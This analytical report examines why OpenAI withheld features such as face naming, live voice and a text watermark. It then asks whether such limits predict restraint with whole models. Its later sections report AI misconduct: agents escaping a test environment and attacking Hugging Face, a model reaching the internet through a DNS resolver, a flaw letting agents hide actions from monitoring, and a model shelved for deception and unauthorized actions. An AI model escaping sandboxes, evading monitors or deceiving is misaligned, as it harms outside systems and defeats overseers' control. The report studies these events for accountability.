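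Together, the experiments support OpenAI's decision not to let a persuasion score from a laboratory test determine whether it can release a model, because a score in paid conversations, even one that beats a champion's, is a poor guide to how many people the model will persuade after release. But they don't support dropping persuasion from the research categories, which are meant for problems like this gap between the laboratory and ordinary use. University researchers began measuring the gap with a single field experiment. Nearly all of this evidence appeared after April 2025, so OpenAI can't have based its decision on it.

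### Where persuasion stands at the end of 2026

OpenAI's release ratings still don't cover persuasion. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated three new models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, but none on persuasion. Its most closely related test measures emotional reliance in users under 18, and Astra did better on it than its predecessor.

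OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the same three categories. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra critical for cybersecurity and high for the other two, according to the card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI has also promised to change the framework again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives hacking ability, monitoring and alignment as the reasons, without mentioning persuasion.

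Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address persuasion again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. In 2025, some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft of the code made testing for such risks voluntary. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the document on 28 May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

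OpenAI set three levels of danger for each of the other systemic risks but none for manipulation. It called its approach "exploratory", said it was only beginning to work out how to assess the risk, and suggested that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI was still rating its models for persuasion fifteen months earlier.

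## Was safety the reason, or was it cost, law or unfinished work?

Safety was a real reason for two of the four limits, those on naming people in photographs and on live voice. It is hard to separate from legal concerns in the case of photographs, and from unfinished infrastructure in the case of voice. OpenAI seems to have held back image output mainly because the pictures were not yet good enough, and the deep research model mainly because developer tools were not ready. These are outside judgments, since OpenAI has not published its internal deliberations on any of the four.

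### Five tests of motive

The reason a company gives at the time is the first evidence to consider. It is stronger evidence if it is specific and if the company gave it before it had a missed deadline to excuse. However, companies choose which reasons to publish and rarely say which mattered most. An unflattering reason is more believable than a flattering one, because few companies would claim a commercial motive if their real concern was safety.

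Documented safety work during the wait shows that people were fixing safety problems. It can't show that the release depended on that work, because something else may have taken longer. A lack of published safety work is only weak evidence that safety wasn't the reason, because OpenAI decides what goes into a system card.

Comparing the released product with what the company first showed also helps. If the company releases it unchanged months later, safety is a poor explanation for the delay. But a company that delays a release for another reason will usually improve its safeguards in the meantime, so a safer product doesn't prove that safety caused the delay.

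Specific evidence of limited computing capacity or inadequate quality supports an explanation other than safety. AI companies are almost always short of computing power, so a general complaint about shortages would fit any delay. If a company postpones a feature for free users because too many subscribers are using it, the delay is much harder to explain any other way. Cost alone is a weaker explanation than capacity because a company can charge more for an expensive feature.

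The last test is what happened just before the company lifted the limit. If the company was waiting for something, such as a finished tool or a new law that settles the matter, it should lift the limit soon after getting it. But unrelated events can also come just before the change, so the timing means little unless there is a reason to connect the event to the decision. The test can't be applied to a limit that is still in place.

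### Two cases with a commercial reason on record

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but users can't read it. They see the answer and a summary of the reasoning written by a model. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, the company said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Its argument about monitoring goes roughly like this:

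1. If the raw reasoning is readable and faithful to how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI can check it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
2. This works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI can't train the reasoning itself to follow its policies or please users.
3. Untrained reasoning may contain things that OpenAI does not want users to see.
4. OpenAI therefore hides it.

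The first two steps are a good argument for leaving the reasoning untrained but a weaker one for hiding it, because OpenAI could have shown it with a warning. The Chinese lab DeepSeek let users read the raw reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025. Competitive advantage explains the secrecy more directly, since rivals who could read o1's reasoning could have trained their own models on it.

OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it taught the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer. Developers also had to pay for the hidden reasoning, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. If o1 wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer, the developer paid for all 4,400 tokens.

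If OpenAI had not stated its commercial motive, outsiders could only have guessed at it, because the safety argument supports the same limit. OpenAI mentioned no such motive in its statements about voice and images, but that is only weak evidence that it had none.

The text watermark OpenAI withheld is a stranger case because it was itself a safeguard. A text watermark slightly changes a model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had discussed the project for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), releasing it was supposedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

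According to the same Journal report, quoted in Willison (2024), people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one in a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023. But in a second survey described in the report, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a text detector would put them off.

OpenAI gave different reasons on 4 August, the day of The Decoder's article, in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that did not mention losing users. It said the method was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could easily defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried about stigmatizing non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write, and about the number of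 false alarms if people checked huge amounts of text. It said it had prioritized marking images and audio, which carried higher risks.

Two years later, OpenAI released a text watermark despite similar weaknesses. The EU AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machines, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI announced its watermark on 5 October. In a note added to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it wrote that it introduced the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act".

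Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported the results of OpenAI's tests of its text watermark. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from. After someone changed a quarter of the words, detection fell to 17%. OpenAI set the detector to flag about 1% of passages that have no watermark. At that rate, a university checking 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would flag about 100 of them.

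OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of such errors and gave access only to approved researchers and expert organizations. This suggests that its doubts in 2024 were sincere. But OpenAI went ahead with a release once the law required one, and it kept the watermark off by default outside the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) described detection as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo quoted the company as saying that a regional start leaves "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

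The regional limit also fits the commercial explanation. In the EU, competitors have to mark their text too, so users who dislike watermarks gain little by switching. Elsewhere, a company that adds watermarks voluntarily runs a greater risk of losing those users. Anthropic still marks text from its newer Claude models worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

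### The four cases compared

| Test | Naming people in photographs | Live voice | Image output | Deep research in the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given at the time | Privacy, law, bias and errors | Safety, user experience and infrastructure | Infrastructure, usability and safety, in May 2024 only | None |
| Safety work during the wait | Refusal training and tests | Red teaming until late June; better refusals | Red teaming by June 2024; new safeguards later | Tests published in February; little known after that |
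| Difference at release | Image input without names | Preset voices and a voice classifier | New checks, but mostly looser rules | Same models, new developer tools |
| Limits on capacity or quality | Some wrong names; no sign of a capacity problem | Unfinished infrastructure for live conversation | A year of work on flawed pictures; too little capacity at launch | Heavy use of computing power; o3 and webhooks not yet available |
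| Just before the limit ended | OpenAI has announced no end to it | Eight weeks of testing with some subscribers | Google's release of a similar feature | Webhooks, released alongside it |
| Verdict | Privacy and law | Safety and infrastructure, in unknown proportions | Mostly quality and priorities | Mostly unfinished tools |

The model's refusal to name people in photos is the clearest case of deliberate restraint, because neither limited computing power nor unfinished work explains it. The model could already recognize celebrities, and giving a name takes no more computing power than refusing. OpenAI also accepted the limit even though it angered blind testers and led the model to refuse harmless questions. Wrong names were a quality problem, but also a safety problem for the person in the photo.

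Safety explains the limits on live voice better than it explains the delay. Voice imitation was an obvious danger, and OpenAI built a classifier to prevent it. The reason for the one-month delay is harder to judge, because nobody outside the company knows whether the work on refusals or the server capacity was ready last.

OpenAI's rules at release fit poorly with the idea that it held back image generation for safety. If OpenAI had waited ten months because the model was dangerous, one would not expect it to let users draw politicians whom the previous model had refused to draw. The best counterargument is that OpenAI spent the time building safeguards precise enough to allow looser rules. That may explain part of the wait, but not why OpenAI didn't release the model earlier under the old rules.

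In the deep research case, OpenAI gave no reason, so the explanation has to be inferred from the order of events. The missing tools arrived over the spring, the last of them together with the model. A safety explanation, by contrast, would require OpenAI to have had a concern it never mentioned and resolved it without telling anyone.

### Laws on faces and voices

Privacy law exists partly to prevent the harms OpenAI described, so legal and safety motives often lead to the same limit. OpenAI rarely named a particular law, and most of the links in this table are inferences.

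| Law | What it might explain | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy act | Refusals to identify faces and voices | Inferred; OpenAI cited laws on faces in general |
| EU data protection law | The same refusals, and later releases in Europe | Inferred |
| EU AI Act on emotion recognition | Later release of voice in the EU | Inferred, and doubtful |
| Rights in a voice or likeness | Preset voices; the withdrawal of Sky | Inferred for the presets; Johansson's account for Sky |
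| EU AI Act on marking AI text | Release of the text watermark in the EU | Documented by OpenAI |

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act was the most expensive of these laws to break in 2023. It covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other identifiers. *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (2024), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a company has to tell people why it is collecting such data and for how long, and get their written consent. People can sue without showing actual injury, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher.

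In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, which required employees to scan their fingers, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without consent was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy act. White Castle said it could owe $17 billion. In another case, a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, and the judge ordered it to pay $5,000 per violation, or $228 million. BNSF eventually settled for $75 million and White Castle for roughly $10 million, but OpenAI could not have counted on a similar reduction.

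An app that names strangers would have difficulty complying with this law because the person who uploads a photo can't consent for the person in it. Suppose users uploaded 20 photos of each of 10,000 Illinois residents, and a court decided that the model had scanned their faces negligently. Under the 2023 ruling, the damages could have reached $1,000 for each of the 200,000 scans, or $200 million.

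In July 2023, ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft already faced a lawsuit under the act. The suit was probably P.M. v. OpenAI, in which users accused the company of violating several of the act's requirements, according to Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?*

There is no public evidence that OpenAI had Illinois in mind when it wrote the refusals. Its card for GPT-4 with vision mentions privacy and "the laws that govern them" without naming any. Deccan Herald mentioned Illinois and Europe, but that was the reporter's observation, not the OpenAI researcher's. ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' policies, connects GPT-4o's refusal to identify speakers with the Illinois act, but this is also its own interpretation.

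The way OpenAI built the limit also doesn't fully fit the Illinois law. The act restricts collecting a face scan, whether or not anyone learns a name from it. A trained refusal can't prevent that, because the model has already processed the face. Blurring faces before the model processes them would be legally safer, and early testers had a version that did this in the summer of 2023. OpenAI's later move from blurring to refusals makes more sense if its main aim was to keep users from learning names.

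OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded that a general image model does not scan face geometry at all. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* excludes photographs and physical descriptions, such as hair or eye color, from its definition of biometric identifiers. That conclusion would fit the compromise with Be My Eyes, which let the app describe faces but not name them. However, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the act may cover photographs that a company uses to scan someone's face, so the position carries some legal risk.

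Public Act 103-0769 also reduced the damages on 2 August 2024. A person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data from them by the same method. In the example of the 10,000 residents, the maximum for negligence would fall from $200 million to $10 million. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the change also applies to cases already pending. OpenAI was still training its models to refuse identification in April 2025, eight months after the amendment, so the risk of enormous damages can't have been its only reason. But $1,000 a person would still add up to a lot of money for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

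European law poses a similar problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to process biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Before it released image input, OpenAI had already switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority.

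Data protection law may also explain why Europeans got several features late. OpenAI initially withheld Advanced Voice Mode from the UK and Switzerland as well as the EU. The UK and Switzerland are not subject to the EU AI Act, but their data protection laws are much like the EU's. OpenAI also withheld deep research from the same countries, though only for three days. It seems to check new products against European rules routinely, so a delay in Europe is weaker evidence that it was concerned about a particular feature.

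The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition probably didn't delay voice in Europe, even though GPT-4o could respond to a speaker's tone. The act bans emotion recognition only in work and education, and the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, more than three months after voice reached the EU. Emotion also isn't on OpenAI's list of traits that GPT-4o should refuse to guess from a voice. In 2023, OpenAI had called it an open question whether models should infer emotions from pictures of people, and discussed this in terms of privacy and fairness.

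The act and OpenAI's rules overlap more on other traits. OpenAI's guidance for customers lists traits that companies may not infer by using biometric data to categorize people, including race, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. GPT-4o had to refuse to guess any of these from a voice. But it also had to refuse to guess intelligence and personality, which are not on the list, so the law can't explain the whole rule.

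People can also have rights in their voice or likeness. The best-known American case resembles the dispute over Sky. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can be unlawful. OpenAI said it had not meant Sky to sound like Johansson, a claim that could have been an important defense if she had sued.

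Tennessee went further with a law that took effect on 1 July 2024, during the extra month's delay to GPT-4o's voice feature. It covers using someone's voice without permission and distributing software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. The law fits a cloning tool such as Voice Engine better than it fits GPT-4o. There is little reason to think it led OpenAI to limit GPT-4o to preset voices at launch, because OpenAI had already announced that limit in May and later attributed it to the risk of impersonation and fraud.

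Consent law may have influenced the later custom voices more. The 2024 amendment in Illinois allows electronic signatures on consent forms and defines a signature to include "an electronic sound". OpenAI requires speakers to record a sentence of consent before a developer can copy their voice. It is unknown whether OpenAI's lawyers had Illinois in mind, and the recorded sentence alone might not meet the act's other requirements.

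### Limits the Preparedness Framework did not require

OpenAI's safety rules did not require any of the four limits. The company began releasing GPT-4 with vision twelve weeks before it published the first Preparedness Framework, so the refusal to name people can't have come from that framework.

GPT-4o and deep research were both rated medium risk, which was low enough for release. GPT-4o would have been rated medium even without its safeguards. The framework had no stricter threshold for releasing models to developers. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI described one evaluation process for models it planned to deploy "in ChatGPT or the API".

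Safety could still have been a reason for these limits. The framework dealt with catastrophes, but a stranger who learns someone's name from a photo, or a criminal who copies a relative's voice, can do serious harm on a smaller scale. OpenAI therefore used its own judgment about these harms. No threshold in the framework had triggered the limits and none determined when OpenAI could lift them, so it could relax its rules on images of public figures in 2025 without a change in any risk score.

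## Do limits on features predict restraint with whole models?

On the evidence so far, limits on features only weakly predict restraint with whole models. In 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release and twice paused the training of others. But both pauses followed a model's escape from a test environment, and the company's main products stayed on sale throughout. There is no sign that its experience with faces, voices or images influenced any of these decisions.

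### Why practice with features might help

To limit a feature, a company has to test it, decide how much failure to accept and make the product team wait. It would need to take the same steps to hold back a whole model. OpenAI took them with live voice. A company without that experience would have to learn them when it already had a dangerous model.

OpenAI also learned from delaying voice that it could move a public launch date without obvious harm, and the next manager who asks for more time can cite that delay as a precedent.

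Practice in staged access may carry over most directly from features to whole models. Before the general release of GPT-4 with vision, OpenAI studied early users' requests and revised its tests. It did much the same with a whole model in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. By November it had separate safeguards for models in research, in internal use and on release, which it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

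### Why it might not

Withholding a feature usually costs a company little, because customers can still buy the rest of the model. OpenAI, for example, sold access to GPT-4o's text output while holding back its voice and image output. A company that withholds a whole model gives up all the revenue from it and may lose customers to a rival. Withholding features is therefore poor evidence that a company would withhold a whole model.

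The limits also often ended without a published finding that the risk had fallen. OpenAI let users generate images of politicians without showing that deepfakes had become less harmful, and opened deep research to developers while prompt injection was still unsolved. If a limit ends because the tools or servers are ready, the company has practiced waiting for a product rather than for evidence of safety. Voice is a partial exception because OpenAI published the improved refusal scores, though it had not announced beforehand what score would be good enough.

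A company that limits more features might even withhold fewer models, because each limit makes releasing the whole model easier to justify. Under the 2023 framework, such limits could lower a risky model's score enough for OpenAI to release it. This is sensible if the limits work.

OpenAI may have rushed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 even though it was cautious about some of the model's features. It held back voice and images but released the text version immediately, although safety staff had reportedly asked for more time. OpenAI denied that report.

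### What evidence would separate the two views

A pause alone can't settle the question, because both views allow for one. A pause would be more informative if the company stopped before anything had gone wrong, when stopping was expensive and a rival was ahead. It would also help if the company had written down in advance what it needed to see before resuming, and let someone else check.

If practice with limiting features causes restraint with whole models, there should be evidence of it inside the company. For example, the same reviewers might handle both kinds of decision, or cite the voice delay when they argue for postponing a model. Outsiders have no such records from OpenAI, but they can look at what the company has said it would do under competitive pressure.

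### The clause on rivals' releases

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which also dropped persuasion, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
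4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's model prevents little extra harm. OpenAI could have made the same argument about identifying people by their faces and cloning voices, which other companies' tools could already do, but it held both back anyway. It was stricter with those features than the clause requires it to be with whole models, which is some evidence for the first view.

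Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." He accused AI companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable systems despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw the clause as a sign of a race to the bottom. He thought it showed that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

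Tegmark's statement is about the whole industry and doesn't address the four conditions. The fourth condition should prevent the simplest kind of race. If every company followed it, no company's safeguards could fall below those of the developer that lowered its standards first. But it lets the least careful company set the minimum for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop half. OpenAI could go down to 60% and still satisfy the fourth condition. Only the third condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

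Marcus's objection is more useful here because it predicts that OpenAI's restraint will give way when a rival gets ahead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new rules, offers a partial defense. It praises OpenAI's promise to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's, and suggests that the clause could make it easier for the company to admit when its safeguards are inadequate. But it expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep the promise, or that the framework is strong enough to constrain the company. It also notes that the 2023 version promised independent audits of OpenAI's risk scores, while the new one leaves outside review up to the company.

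No event has obviously tested the clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model that the company had rated critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI justified releasing the model by citing its stronger safeguards.

### Four later decisions

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing "adult mode" | Age checks and other priorities | Planned for December 2025; on hold indefinitely by March 2026 | One feature | That it was missing |
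| First training pause | Attack on Hugging Face; a possible critical rating for Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delayed research and more monitoring | The attack, but not the pause |
| Second training pause | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Up to 11 days | Work on the most capable models | One software flaw found during the pause |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorized actions in internal tests | Permanent, but a successor followed in November | An improved flagship model | That OpenAI did not release it |

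Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would loosen a limit on ChatGPT by allowing erotica for verified adults from December, once the company had better ways of telling adults from minors. OpenAI moved the date for this "adult mode" to early 2026, then postponed it again in March, saying that other work mattered to more users. The Financial Times reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The delays show that the company could disappoint customers over a feature for months. They are weak evidence about whole models, because ChatGPT stayed on sale and OpenAI attributed the March delay to its priorities.

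The first pause is a more direct test. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that thousands of agents had escaped their test environment and hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

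Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped development over safety. She added that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to a pause once a model reached the critical level, and OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached it. A serious attack and a written rule about whole models are enough to explain the decision without any habits learned from limiting features. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

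OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported revenue of $6.7 billion for the three months to June, or about $15 million every five hours. Lost research time may have cost OpenAI far more than the computing, but it gave no figure. According to Liu, Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

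Liu also relayed a suspicion from people online that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that this happened, and the attack on Hugging Face was real. But outsiders could not inspect the training runs, and OpenAI had not yet published its full technical report on the attack. OpenAI's governance framework for California and EU law may not cover a model still in training, since the risk processes it describes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally.

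The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model working on an information-search task found that it could send messages through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used this to query a public chatbot. It was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red teaming. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to pause again.

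This time OpenAI had at least stated a condition for resuming. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and the Brotli project has since published a record of it. The record is good evidence that the testing took place, but it doesn't show that the test environments are now secure. The report came out on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed.

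METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, came closest to providing an outside check. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that they had not verified this.

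OpenAI later described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because it was short of computing power. If the pause freed some capacity for customers, that would have offset part of the disadvantage, but it is unknown whether it did, so the net effect is hard to estimate.

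### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that restraint with features carries over to whole models, because OpenAI stopped it before customers had used it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar." Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Internal reviews exist to find faults like these, and admitting to them was unflattering.

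But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a smaller sacrifice than it first appears. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved model, compared with a delay of about a month for live voice in 2024.

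The timing also makes the motive harder to judge. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and amid pressure on the industry over its models' behavior. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Jain's explanation could still be true, but the statement Beaumont quoted included no test scores, so outsiders could not check how far the model had fallen short.

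### How much can one company show?

All these cases come from a company that limits features, so they can't show whether a company that doesn't would have behaved differently. Anthropic would be a useful comparison because its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, as Axios reported. A researcher could list the features each company had withheld before the summer of 2026, then compare what each company paused, for how long, and what it gave up by pausing.

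The three decisions about whole models are not independent either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra exactly ten weeks after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, so alarm over that summer's events could explain all three. Outsiders also mostly hear about restraint when the company announces it or a newspaper finds out. They rarely learn about models that OpenAI quietly dropped, or that staff wanted to delay but couldn't.

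The cases support only the narrower claim that a company that often limits features can also stop work on a whole model for a few weeks, at least when it has other models to sell. They can't show whether OpenAI would stop for six months if a rival were ahead and no recent incident were in the news.
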